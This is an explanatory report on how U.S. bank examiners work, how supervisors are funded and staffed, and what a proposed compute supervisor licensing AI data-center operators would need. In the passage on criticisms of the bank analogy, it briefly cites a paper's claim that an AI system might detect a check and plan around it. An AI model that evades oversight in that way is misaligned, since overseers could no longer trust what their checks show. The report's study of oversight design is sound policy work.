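# Funding, Staffing and Technical Expertise of Bank Supervisors, and What a Compute Supervisor Would Need

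## What bank examiners do, and what a compute supervisor would be

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by officials who inspect them, judge how soundly their managers run them and demand corrections. The officials who do the inspecting are called examiners. U.S. states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government joined them after the National Banking Act of 1863. Some writers on AI policy have recently proposed that governments oversee advanced AI in a similar way. In one version of the proposal, a compute supervisor, which does not exist today, would license the companies that operate the largest data centers used to train and run AI systems, and would examine those companies continuously.

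### Supervision and regulation

Regulation means writing general rules that bind every firm of a given kind. A capital rule, for instance, requires banks to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervision deals with one bank at a time and extends to conduct that no rule forbids.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, met its capital requirements even while it was insolvent at market prices. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, recounts the failure in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). The bank served startups and had put much of their money into long-dated, government-backed bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose steeply in 2022. The capital rules for banks of its size let it leave these losses out of its reported capital as long as it did not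 sell the bonds, so its capital ratios stayed well above the legal minimum. By the end of that year, its equity was about minus $3 billion at market prices, while its accounts showed $15 billion. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money once they doubted the bank. On March 8 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

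An official who only checked compliance would have passed the bank's capital. An examiner has to ask whether a bank that obeys the rules is still taking the kind of risk they exist to limit. Tarullo explains that nobody can measure a bank's chance of failure directly, whereas an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney. Banking rules therefore rely on proxies such as capital, and a bank can satisfy a proxy while defeating its purpose. For example, an early international capital standard required no capital against credit lines of up to one year but required it against longer ones, so banks wrote many lines that ran for just under a year. Two supervisors from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw and reported this practice, which was not visible to the public.

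Supervisors can also examine an issue before their agencies write specific rules for it. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that federal examiners now raise AI in every routine bank examination, though their agencies have not yet required any specific practices. According to The Daily Record (2026), AI is changing faster than agencies usually write rules, and formal guidance could soon go out of date.

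### The course of an examination

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters national banks, describes a supervisory cycle of 12 or 18 months, based on federal requirements, in an early edition of its manual *Bank Supervision Process*. Each cycle includes a full-scope examination, which is broad enough for examiners to rate the bank and reach a conclusion about its risks.

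Examiners first plan the examination. The OCC's handbook sets out a core set of checks and longer procedures for specialist areas. Examiners decide which of the longer procedures a particular bank needs, either at the outset or once early results come in. The team then asks the bank for documents, such as loan files, board minutes and internal audit reports. An essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research center in London, describes examinations that last six to twelve weeks, with teams of up to a dozen people and repeated exchanges over what the bank has supplied and what it means.

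On site, examiners interview managers and compare the paperwork with what the staff actually do. They cannot read every loan file in a large bank, so they take samples. In a judgmental sample, the examiner picks the files most likely to reveal problems, such as large loans to a weak industry. In a statistical sample, the examiner picks files at random and can therefore draw conclusions about the files left unread. If 5 percent of a bank's loans have faulty paperwork, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). A judgmental sample may find the worst loan sooner, but examiners cannot use it to calculate this kind of probability.

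The examination ends in findings and a rating. Examiners notify the bank of findings that call for correction, in notices such as "matters requiring attention." The rating system, CAMELS, is named after its components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank an overall score on the same scale. In September 2025, 93 percent of the banks under the OCC had an overall score of 1 or 2, according to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. A bank with a poor score pays higher deposit insurance premiums and must seek approval before changing its directors or senior managers.

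The bank then proposes a plan of correction, and examiners later check whether the bank has carried it out. Most of what examiners tell a bank is not legally binding. Tarullo notes that banks usually comply anyway. They have reason to, because the examiner's agency can hold up a merger, impose fines, remove a bank's officers or order the bank to stop an unsafe practice.

### Who examines which banks

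A bank needs a charter, in effect a license, from either the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, examines the federally chartered banks. In September 2025 it supervised 961 national banks and federal savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks, which together held about $16.7 trillion in assets. Its funding comes mainly from assessments, which are compulsory charges on those banks.

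State agencies and a federal partner share the work of examining state-chartered banks. The partner is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, for the rest. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks. It was the federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, while the FDIC was the federal supervisor of Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. All three banks failed in the same spring.

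Supervision of the largest banks is continuous. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies, according to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Such a team reads the bank's daily, weekly and monthly internal reports, meets its managers regularly, and examines particular subjects in more depth. Whether the team's members work in the bank's offices is a practical matter. The OCC tends to station people there, while British regulators tend not to.

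Large banks are supervised continuously partly because a bank can redirect money into a new line of lending far faster than a manufacturer can retool a factory, and a bad loan may perform well for years before a recession exposes it. Annual visits would miss a good deal. These banks are also so large that each takes years to understand, and the failure of one would hurt people who never dealt with it. Continuous supervision is expensive, however, and the essay concedes that it is practical only where there are few firms.

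### Why the work depends on judgment

Congress has told the banking agencies to prevent "unsafe or unsound" practices without saying how safe a bank should be. Examiners have to decide whether a particular bank's concentration of loans is tolerable in a given year, or whether an explanation from its management is good enough.

When Silicon Valley Bank's own models gave unfavorable results on interest rate and liquidity risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices, and its examiners did not act quickly or forcefully. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a required reserve of cash and easily sold assets. Its managers argued that the shortfall was "operational" and not "real," and the examiners may have accepted this. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the high credit quality of the bank's bonds had apparently reassured the examiners, although rising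 interest rates were reducing the bonds' market value.

These were failures to understand what the documents meant, so more documents would not have prevented them. A stricter manual might not have either. Tarullo argues that when agencies direct and standardize the work of front-line examiners, they may discourage the judgment that justifies having examiners. He acknowledges that his evidence has limits. The public sees the inside of supervision mostly after a bank has failed, when earlier decisions look worse than they did at the time, and broader studies, though inconsistent, suggest on the whole that supervision has made banks safer. Still, if supervision relies on judgment, the quality of that judgment depends heavily on whom the agency hires and how it trains them.

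### Clusters and the companies that run them

A compute supervisor would need people with the same sort of judgment about very different machinery. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. A cluster is many accelerators linked by a fast network so they can work on one job. A compute operator is a company that runs large clusters for its own models or to rent to others, and many do both.

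The scheduler is the software that decides which customer's job runs on which machines and when, and keeps a record. For an examiner, that record would be something like a bank's loan book, a list of who received the scarce resource and how much. It would not by itself show what a job was for. Customer screening is the operator's check of who its customers are, who owns them and what they intend to run. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their customers. GZERO Media's *Banking rules are coming to AI* traces the American rules to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and their expansion after the September 11, 2001 attacks. An examiner would test these records and checks against the machines themselves, which raises its own technical problems.

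### Who has proposed a compute supervisor

The idea of both licensing compute operators and examining them as bank supervisors examine banks has no single well-known author. Its parts come from several proposals that differ over whom to supervise.

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, applies the method of bank supervision to the companies that build AI models. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting reports and spreading good practice. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Wills prefers this to detailed rules because nobody yet knows which rules would be right, and because officials would learn about the technology while supervising it.

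Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would supervise data centers more directly, using nuclear oversight as a model. Companies would report large data centers and large training runs to the government. Auditors of the biggest sites would receive anonymized usage reports, and inspectors might eventually visit to check that the chips had not been tampered with and that the reports were accurate. Companies that refused oversight could lose access to the newest chips, much as if they had lost a license. Belfield argues for starting with hardware on the grounds that advanced chips are scarce and physical, and that only five to ten companies can gather enough of them. He accepts that this argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many small sites, or need much less computing power for the same result.

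A narrower proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, would have the US government ensure that operators screen their customers. In January 2024, President Biden's Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud companies.

Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under a government agency's oversight. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar body to examine AI developers, funded by charges on compute operators.

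Some people who favor oversight criticize the analogy with banks. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that bank supervision stops at national borders, which frontier AI crosses easily, and that an AI system, unlike a loan, might detect a check and plan around it. The paper also predicts that supervisors will depend on the laboratories for access and for the expertise to interpret what they see. It argues that lasting oversight will need a statute, with licensing and compulsory reporting.

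### Legal status in December 2026

As far as public sources show, by December 2026 no government had given any body the power to license compute operators and examine them continuously. Some financial supervisors examine cloud companies, but they do so to protect the banks that rent from them. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of computing power, but the threshold identifies models rather than compute operators.

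The evidence is strongest for the United States. In July 2026 the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order for a self-regulatory body then circulated inside the government and stalled, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September the White House instead announced an accord with the companies. At its launch the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

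Under the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor on contract sees what the contract provides for, while a bank examiner has a legal right to the bank's records whether or not the bank agrees.

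Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 legislative framework proposed a new tax, disclosure and enforcement regime for data centers, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

### Capture and the two kinds of independence

Capture is a supervisor's drift toward serving the interests of the firms it supervises. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes material capture, in which the prospect of a well-paid job at the firm makes officials more lenient, from cultural capture, in which years of daily contact lead officials to see things as the firm's staff do. Close supervision makes both more likely, because examiners spend so much time with one company and have so much discretion over what to pursue. Wills thinks the danger is even greater where the industry pays far more than the government and knows far more about the technology.

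A supervisor is independent of the industry if it can reach and enforce findings that firms dislike, and independent of politicians if it can do so when a president or legislator would prefer otherwise. An agency may have one kind of independence without the other. Tarullo describes the current administration's appointees as favoring a light touch and cutting supervisory staff. Such political pressure can weaken supervision even when the industry has not captured any examiners. But the weaknesses at the three banks that failed in 2023 had lasted for years under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties, so shielding supervisors from politics would not have been enough.

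Arrangements that make a supervisor more independent of the president can make it less independent of industry, and the reverse. Thomas writes that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He would therefore give responsibility for AI rules to a private nonprofit board that the president cannot dismiss, with independent members outnumbering the industry's. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws the opposite lesson from finance, which is that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part but public oversight has to lead.

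*Experts Everywhere* (A Plebe's Site, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes an article by two Wharton School professors who suggest creating a public body. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, while its expert staff would be protected from day-to-day political pressure. Fees from the AI industry could pay for the body.

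## How bank supervision is paid for

Financial supervisors in the United States get their money mainly from fees on the firms they supervise, insurance premiums, the central bank's earnings, and annual appropriations from Congress. The source affects who can expand or cut a supervisor's staff. It also matters when banks begin to fail, because the supervisor then has more work and may have less income.

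### Four sources of money

The OCC gets about 94 percent of its revenue from assessments on the banks it supervises and most of the rest from interest on Treasury securities, according to its fiscal 2027 budget document. It receives no appropriations from Congress. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the agency, decides what to charge banks and how to spend the money. Until 1948, Congress funded the OCC's headquarters, but banks paid the examiners directly, according to Wall (2017) in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Notes from the Vault* series. Direct payment was meant to shield examiners from federal budget pressures. State banking departments are also funded mainly by charges to the banks they license, though states differ on whether the legislature must approve the spending.

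The FDIC is funded by the premiums banks pay to insure their customers' deposits. The premiums go into a fund that repays depositors when a bank fails and also covers the agency's running costs, including examiners. The FDIC also calls these premiums "assessments", but it sets them according to the needs of the fund, not the cost of supervision. The fund must hold at least 1.35 percent of insured deposits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025), and the FDIC sets premiums to meet its own target, which is at or above that level. In a memo by Gentry (2025), *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget*, FDIC staff asked the agency's board for about $2.5 billion and 5,386 positions for 2026, a fifth fewer positions than in the original 2025 budget. Of those positions, 1,506 were for examiners of banks' financial risks and 378 were for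 examiners of compliance with consumer law.

The Federal Reserve pays its supervisors out of its earnings as a central bank, mainly interest on the government bonds and mortgage-backed securities it buys to carry out monetary policy. In 2023 its operating expenses were $7.7 billion, which covered much besides supervision. In normal times the Federal Reserve hands its surplus to the Treasury, so spending on examiners reduces what the Treasury receives. Taxpayers therefore bear the cost, although Congress never votes on it.

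An appropriation is money that the legislature grants to an agency, usually each year. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures and other derivatives markets, depends on appropriations from general tax revenue and spent $441 million in fiscal 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects fees from the securities industry, but Congress decides each year how much the agency may spend, and the SEC sets its fees to match. So an industry can pay for its own supervision while the legislature keeps control of the budget.

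### How the OCC calculates a bank's bill

The OCC's schedule resembles an income tax whose rate falls as income rises. It sorts banks into eleven brackets by total assets. Each bracket has a base amount, which every bank in it pays, and a marginal rate, which applies only to the assets above the bottom of the bracket:

six-month bill = base amount + marginal rate × (assets − bottom of the bracket)

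Under the 2026 rates in the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025), a bank with $10 billion in assets owes $346,003 for six months. It falls in the bracket from $6 billion to $20 billion, which has a base amount of $226,287 and a marginal rate of 0.000029929, or about $3 per $100,000. The marginal rate applies to the $4 billion above the bottom of the bracket and adds $119,716 to the base amount.

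A bank with $1 trillion in assets falls in the top bracket, which starts at $250 billion. For six months, it pays a base amount of $7,031,393 plus 0.000027447 of the $750 billion above that threshold, or $20,585,250. The total is $27,616,643. The table compares these two banks with two smaller ones, all at 2026 rates and before any adjustment.

| Total assets | Six-month bill | Yearly bill | Yearly cost per $100,000 of assets |
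|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $8,846 | $17,692 | $17.69 |
| $1 billion | $46,020 | $92,040 | $9.20 |
| $10 billion | $346,003 | $692,006 | $6.92 |
| $1 trillion | $27,616,643 | $55,233,286 | $5.52 |

A bank with $1 trillion in assets is a hundred times the size of one with $10 billion, but pays about eighty times as much in fees. The OCC's *Assessment of Fees* (2014) attributes the lower fee per dollar of assets to economies of scale in examining banks. Most of the fall occurs among small banks. The rate drops by almost half between $100 million and $1 billion in assets, but by only a fifth between $10 billion and $1 trillion.

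The OCC collects payment from each bank twice a year. The payment due on March 31 covers January to June and depends on the assets the bank reported for December 31. The payment due on September 30 covers July to December and depends on the assets reported for June 30. The OCC sends an invoice and then takes the money from the bank's account.

Weak banks pay a surcharge because they take up more of the examiners' time. The surcharge is 50 percent for a bank with an overall CAMELS rating of 3 and 100 percent for a bank rated 4 or 5. A rating of 4 doubles the $10 billion bank's six-month bill to $692,006. The same rating adds $7.0 million, or about a quarter, to the trillion-dollar bank's bill, because the surcharge applies only to the part of the bill based on the first $250 billion of assets. Until the end of 2024 the limit was $40 billion, according to the OCC (2024). Under that limit, the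 trillion-dollar bank's surcharge would be $1.2 million at 2026 rates.

If one company owns several national banks, each one except the largest is a "non-lead" bank and pays 12 percent less. A non-lead bank with $10 billion in assets would pay $304,483 for six months.

Total assets are a poor guide to how much work it takes to supervise some banks. A trust bank may manage billions of dollars in client assets that never appear on its balance sheet, so independent trust banks pay an extra charge based on the assets they manage. Independent credit card banks pay an extra charge based on the card debts they have moved off their books. The OCC bills for special examinations and investigations by the hour, at a rate of $137 in 2026.

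### Fee cuts since 2025

The OCC cut these rates for the payment due in September 2025, by 30 percent on assets up to $40 billion and by 22 percent on assets above that, and reduced the hourly fee from $176 to $137. Comptroller Jonathan Gould said the agency was working more efficiently, by using technology and concentrating on material financial risks, and was passing the savings on to banks, according to the OCC (2025). The OCC kept the lower rates for 2026. On December 1, 2026, it announced a further cut of 25 percent for 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026).

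The two cuts compound, so a rate that falls by 30 percent and then 25 percent ends up 47.5 percent lower, and one that falls by 22 percent and then 25 percent ends up 41.5 percent lower. For large banks, the drop is somewhat smaller when measured from 2024, because the OCC raised the rate on assets above $40 billion by 16 percent in January 2025. The rate on those assets will be about a third lower in 2027 than in 2024. If the new cut applies evenly across the schedule, the $10 billion bank will pay about $519,000 for 2027 and the trillion-dollar bank about $41 million.

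The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* gives two reasons for the lower charges, reduced operating costs and a surplus that had outgrown the agency's budget needs. The OCC also hopes that cheaper supervision will attract new banks to federal charters. The hourly fee falls to $131. From September 2027 the OCC will take 35 percent off its charge on assets that back payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

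The OCC has been reducing its staff as it cuts costs. It spent $1.30 billion in fiscal 2025, about three-quarters of it on pay and benefits. It had the equivalent of 3,482 full-time staff that year and expected to have 2,767 in fiscal 2026, a drop of a fifth, with spending of $1.20 billion. For fiscal 2027 it planned for 2,754 staff and spending of $1.15 billion. The staff totals include people who write rules, process charters and run the agency, so the number of examiners is lower.

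The OCC prepared that plan before it decided on the cut for 2027, and assumed that assessments would bring in $1.09 billion. If they brought in a quarter less and everything else went as planned, the agency would run about $250 million short over the year. It could cover this from its reserves for some time, since it expected to begin fiscal 2027 with $1.73 billion in them. The shortfall may also be smaller. The agency describes the cut as slowing the growth of its surplus, which suggests that it has been spending less, or collecting more, than planned. These figures are not enough to tell whether a smaller staff is doing the same work more efficiently or doing less of it.

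### What happens in a banking crisis

In a banking crisis, a supervisor funded by assessments loses income while the weakened banks that remain need closer attention. Its income depends on the assets of the banks it supervises, and those assets shrink as banks fail or cut their lending. If a bank leaves the OCC's supervision after the date for measuring its assets but before the collection date, the OCC refunds half of the six-month charge, and the bank pays no later assessments.

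The surcharge on poorly rated banks has the opposite effect, since downgrades raise revenue. But a downgrade affects the bill only from the next measuring date, up to six months later, and the surcharge falls on the banks least able to pay it. The OCC's reserve gives better protection. It stood at $1.76 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, enough to run the agency for well over a year with no income. A supervisor that returns its surplus to the industry in good years gives up some of this protection.

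The risk is greatest where one firm pays a large part of the budget. Washington Mutual, which failed in September 2008, was the largest institution under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), then the federal supervisor of savings institutions. Its fees covered 12 to 15 percent of the OTS budget, according to the opening statement at a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. A former OTS director told the committee that the bank provided 12 to 13 percent of fee revenue, and denied feeling beholden to it. He added that at its peak it held about 23 percent of the assets the OTS supervised, so it paid well below the average rate for its size. The OTS could lose about an eighth of its fee income from a single failure, during a housing crash that was also hurting the other institutions it supervised.

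The OCC faces this risk even though about a thousand institutions pay its assessments. A bank with $3 trillion in assets would owe about $165 million for 2026, or 15 percent of the assessments the OCC expected for that fiscal year. A compute supervisor might license only a handful of companies, and if one failed or merged, the supervisor could lose a much larger share of its income. If it relied on assessments, it would need a large reserve from early on.

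Insurance premiums spread the cost of a crisis over the banks that survive it. Bank failures drain the FDIC's insurance fund, and the FDIC then has to rebuild it, if necessary by raising premiums while many banks are still weak. In the meantime, the fund can pay for the extra work the failures create. The FDIC's spending grew by 7.7 percent a year from 2020 to 2024, and the Congressional Research Service attributes the increase largely to three substantial bank failures.

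The FDIC also budgets separately for bank failures. For 2026, staff requested $200 million to deal with failed and nearly failed banks, including $29 million with no assigned use, so that the agency could respond quickly to a surge in failures. Staff cannot move this money to routine supervision, so the $29 million could not pay for more examiners at open banks unless the board changed the budget.

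The Federal Reserve's income barely depends on the health of the banks it supervises. It is exposed to interest rates, because it pays interest on the money that banks deposit with it. When rates rose, that cost overtook its income, and it lost $77.6 billion in 2024 and $18.7 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Operating Losses Down in 2025 as Interest Expenses Fell* (2026). It kept paying its examiners, which a central bank can do because it creates the money it spends. It records the losses as a "deferred asset," meaning future profits that it will keep before it resumes payments to the Treasury. The Federal Reserve (2026) put this asset at $243.9 billion at the end of March 2026. No other supervisor could run up losses like these, but Congress can fund an agency from the Federal Reserve's income, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

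Appropriations do not depend on the condition of the industry. In a crisis Congress can give a supervisor any amount of money, but only once a majority agrees, which may be too late to prevent the damage. Wall's example is the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which from 1992 to 2008 supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. The companies paid OFHEO's costs through fees, but OFHEO could spend the money only with the approval of Congress, so the companies lobbied Congress to keep the agency's budget small. A former head of the agency said that with a bank regulator's funding he would have had 60 examiners instead of the 10 to 15 he employed. A 2004 proposal would have withheld part of OFHEO's money until its director resigned.

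By the time of the financial crisis, the two companies held or guaranteed more than $2 trillion of mortgages with $35.7 billion of capital, less than 2 percent of that amount. The Treasury put more than $187 billion into them. More examiners might not have prevented this, since the law that created OFHEO also gave it weaker powers over capital and enforcement than the banking agencies had. Congress replaced OFHEO in 2008 with an agency whose budget needs no congressional approval.

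### The objection that Congress loses control

The annual budget vote is one of the main ways elected officials control an agency. They can use it to enlarge one program, forbid spending on another, or cut the funding of an agency whose policies they dislike. Wall notes that changing an agency's powers by statute is much harder, because the agency's supporters need only block the new law, whereas its budget must win a majority every year. Without the annual vote, an agency may pursue policies that the current Congress opposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* also says that independence can make regulators less accountable to elected officials, at least in the short term.

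Wall still defends the banking agencies' exemption. He argues that members of Congress seldom review an agency methodically and mostly respond to complaints. Because bank examinations are confidential, the complaints they hear about examiners come from banks. Spending less on examiners also improves this year's budget, while the cost of a failure they might have prevented falls on a later one. He adds that the agencies are careful not to provoke Congress, which could still end their exemption by statute. In 2017 all three agreed to follow the spirit of a presidential hiring freeze that did not legally bind them. Wall worked for a Federal Reserve bank, which benefits from the arrangement he defends, but he also reports an example that counts against it. In the 2000s, members of Congress resisted international capital rules that would have let the largest US banks hold less capital, and American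 banks entered the financial crisis with relatively more capital than many foreign competitors. He attributes this resistance to small banks, which opposed the rules because they expected them to favor their larger rivals. OFHEO supervised no smaller rivals of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that could have played the same role.

The dispute has been fiercest over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 to enforce consumer finance law. The firms it supervises pay it no assessments. Its director decides what the agency reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a cap. Congress originally set the cap at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted each year for labor costs. That came to $598 million for fiscal 2013 and $823 million for fiscal 2025. The Federal Reserve has no say in how the CFPB spends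 the money, and the law bars the congressional appropriations committees from reviewing the funds. Critics therefore saw the bureau as unaccountable. Supporters replied that predictable funding protected it from political pressure, and that Congress could still question the director, order audits and change the law.

Opponents also argued that the arrangement violated the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, under which money may leave the Treasury only if a law appropriates it. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this argument 7-2 in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*, holding that the statute creating the CFPB's funding was a valid appropriation even though Congress does not approve the money each year. The decision removed a serious legal doubt about funding a federal agency through a standing law.

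Freedom from the annual vote had spared the CFPB yearly bargaining over its budget, but it did not stop Congress from changing the law that capped what the bureau could request. In 2025 Congress lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent of the 2009 figure. The new limit was $445 million, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026), about 40 percent less than the $729 million the bureau had received in fiscal 2024.

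The bureau's leaders could cut its income without Congress. In fiscal 2018 its acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money for one quarter and drew on its reserve instead. Russell Vought, who became acting director in February 2025, also declined to ask for more money. That November the Justice Department advised that he could not lawfully ask for it. The law funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings," which the department interpreted as profits, and the Federal Reserve had none. Nobody had tested this interpretation in court, Fortune (2025) reported. On December 30 Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected it, holding that earnings meant everything the Federal Reserve takes in. She noted that the transfers had continued through the loss-making years since 2022, according to Banking Dive. Vought requested funds in January 2026.

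Two more judges reached similar conclusions that year. One of them ruled in September that the attempt to halt the funding was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). The attorneys general of 22 jurisdictions had jointly brought that case (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*). Consumer Finance Monitor disagrees, arguing in *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) that the bureau cannot lawfully draw on a central bank that is losing money, and that reading "earnings" as revenue creates a new problem under the Appropriations Clause.

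The other ruling, from Judge Edward Davila in March, requires the CFPB to keep requesting money and has no end date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). The CFPB must request "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary," so a director who believes the bureau needs very little can still ask for very little, much as a Comptroller who wants a smaller OCC can lower its fees.

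## The pay gap between supervisors and the industry

Bank supervisors in the United States pay their staff more than most federal agencies do, but they pay less than banks do for the scarcest skills. A compute supervisor would face a wider pay gap, because it would need engineers whom AI laboratories and cloud companies also want.

### Pay comparability

Most civilian federal agencies pay by the General Schedule, a table of fifteen grades with ten steps each. Federal bank supervisors set their own pay scales. At the OCC, the U.S. Code's *Employees of Office of Comptroller of the Currency; appointment; compensation and benefits* allows the Comptroller to set pay without regard to the federal rules on grades and salaries, and to offer any type of benefit that another federal bank supervisor offers or could lawfully offer.

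Congress attached a condition to this freedom in the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which it passed during the savings and loan crisis. *Comparability in compensation schedules*, the current text in the U.S. Code, requires seven agencies, including the OCC, the FDIC and the CFPB, to tell one another and Congress what they pay and to "seek to maintain comparability" in their pay.

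The word "seek" leaves room for differences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ten financial regulators in *Financial Regulators* (2007). Officials at these agencies said they had never aimed for identical pay and benefits, and their pay ranges varied with their budgets and staffing needs. Some of the duties also applied in only one direction. The SEC had to keep up with the bank supervisors, which had no such duty toward the SEC. Five agencies had to seek comparability with the Federal Reserve Board, which had no duty to do the same and only agreed to share its figures.

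According to GAO, Congress wanted to help the agencies recruit and to stop them from competing with each other for staff. Comparing pay among supervisors helps limit that competition. A duty to match banks' pay would have helped more with recruiting, but it would also have made the cost of supervision rise with bankers' bonuses in every boom.

Few employees moved between regulators. Moves peaked in 1991, when 97 of the 1,229 people who moved or resigned went to another financial regulator. In 1997, only 16 of 1,362 did. GAO's figures start in 1990, after the law took effect, so they cannot show whether the law caused this. Of the 15,627 people who left voluntarily between 1990 and 2006, not counting retirements, 86 percent resigned from the federal government altogether, and making pay comparable among regulators does not change what these people could earn outside government.

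Congress has extended the arrangement to other agencies since 1989, adding the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 2002 and the CFPB in 2010, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code. Without a similar provision, a compute supervisor would probably have to hire its engineers on the General Schedule.

### What examiners earn

Entry-level examiners at the FDIC start at grade 7 of the agency's own pay scale, in posts such as *Financial Institution Specialist (Compliance), CG-0570-7*. In 2022 the FDIC raised the minimum base salary at this grade to $54,000 to keep attracting recruits, according to *Financial Institution Specialist and Financial Institution Examiner CG-07/09/11 Pay Review* (2022), a fact sheet posted by the National Treasury Employees Union. Examiners also receive a locality supplement that reflects local labor costs.

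A commissioned examiner has completed their agency's training and tests and may lead examinations. At the FDIC, some posts in grades 13 and 14 are open only to commissioned examiners. The OCC puts newly commissioned examiners in the fifth of its nine pay bands and senior examiners in the sixth. A promotion to a higher band adds 10 percent to base pay. In Washington, a senior examiner who advises on troubled banks could earn between $135,550 and $251,879, according to the OCC's *National Bank Examiner (Problem Bank Specialist), NB-570-VI* (2026).

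The table also includes a technology specialist who assesses banks' defenses against cyberattack, from the FDIC's *IT Cybersecurity Specialist (Critical Infrastructure Protection)* (2026), and an examiner who leads a team examining a large bank, from the OCC's *Supervisory National Bank Examiner (Examiner-in-Charge), NB-570-VII.2* (2026). The right-hand column gives rounded figures for Washington from the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026).

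| Job | Advertised salary | General Schedule in Washington, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level examiner, FDIC (2024) | $67,756–$88,015 | $58,000–$75,000 (grade 7) |
| Review examiner, FDIC (2026) | $133,964–$257,500 | $122,000–$187,000 (grades 13 and 14) |
| Technology specialist, FDIC (2026) | $186,206–$257,500 | $169,000–$197,000 (grade 15) |
| Examiner-in-charge of a large bank, OCC, New York (2026) | $214,522–$315,400 | No equivalent; the scale stops at $197,000 |

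The matches are approximate because the agencies' grades do not correspond exactly to the federal ones and some of the jobs are outside Washington. In the cheapest parts of the country, a federal employee at grade 7 starts at $50,460, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's copy of the scale, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-RUS* (2026). Bank supervisors' pay advantage is clearest at the top of each range. The FDIC's cap of $257,500 for these jobs is about 30 percent above the highest General Schedule salary.

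The bank employees whose jobs are most like an examiner's work in internal audit, risk management and compliance. Junior staff in these jobs do not obviously earn more than examiners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of compliance officers at about $78,000 in May 2024, which is within the FDIC's range for new recruits. That median covers every level of experience and many employers besides banks, so it is only a rough guide to junior pay at banks.

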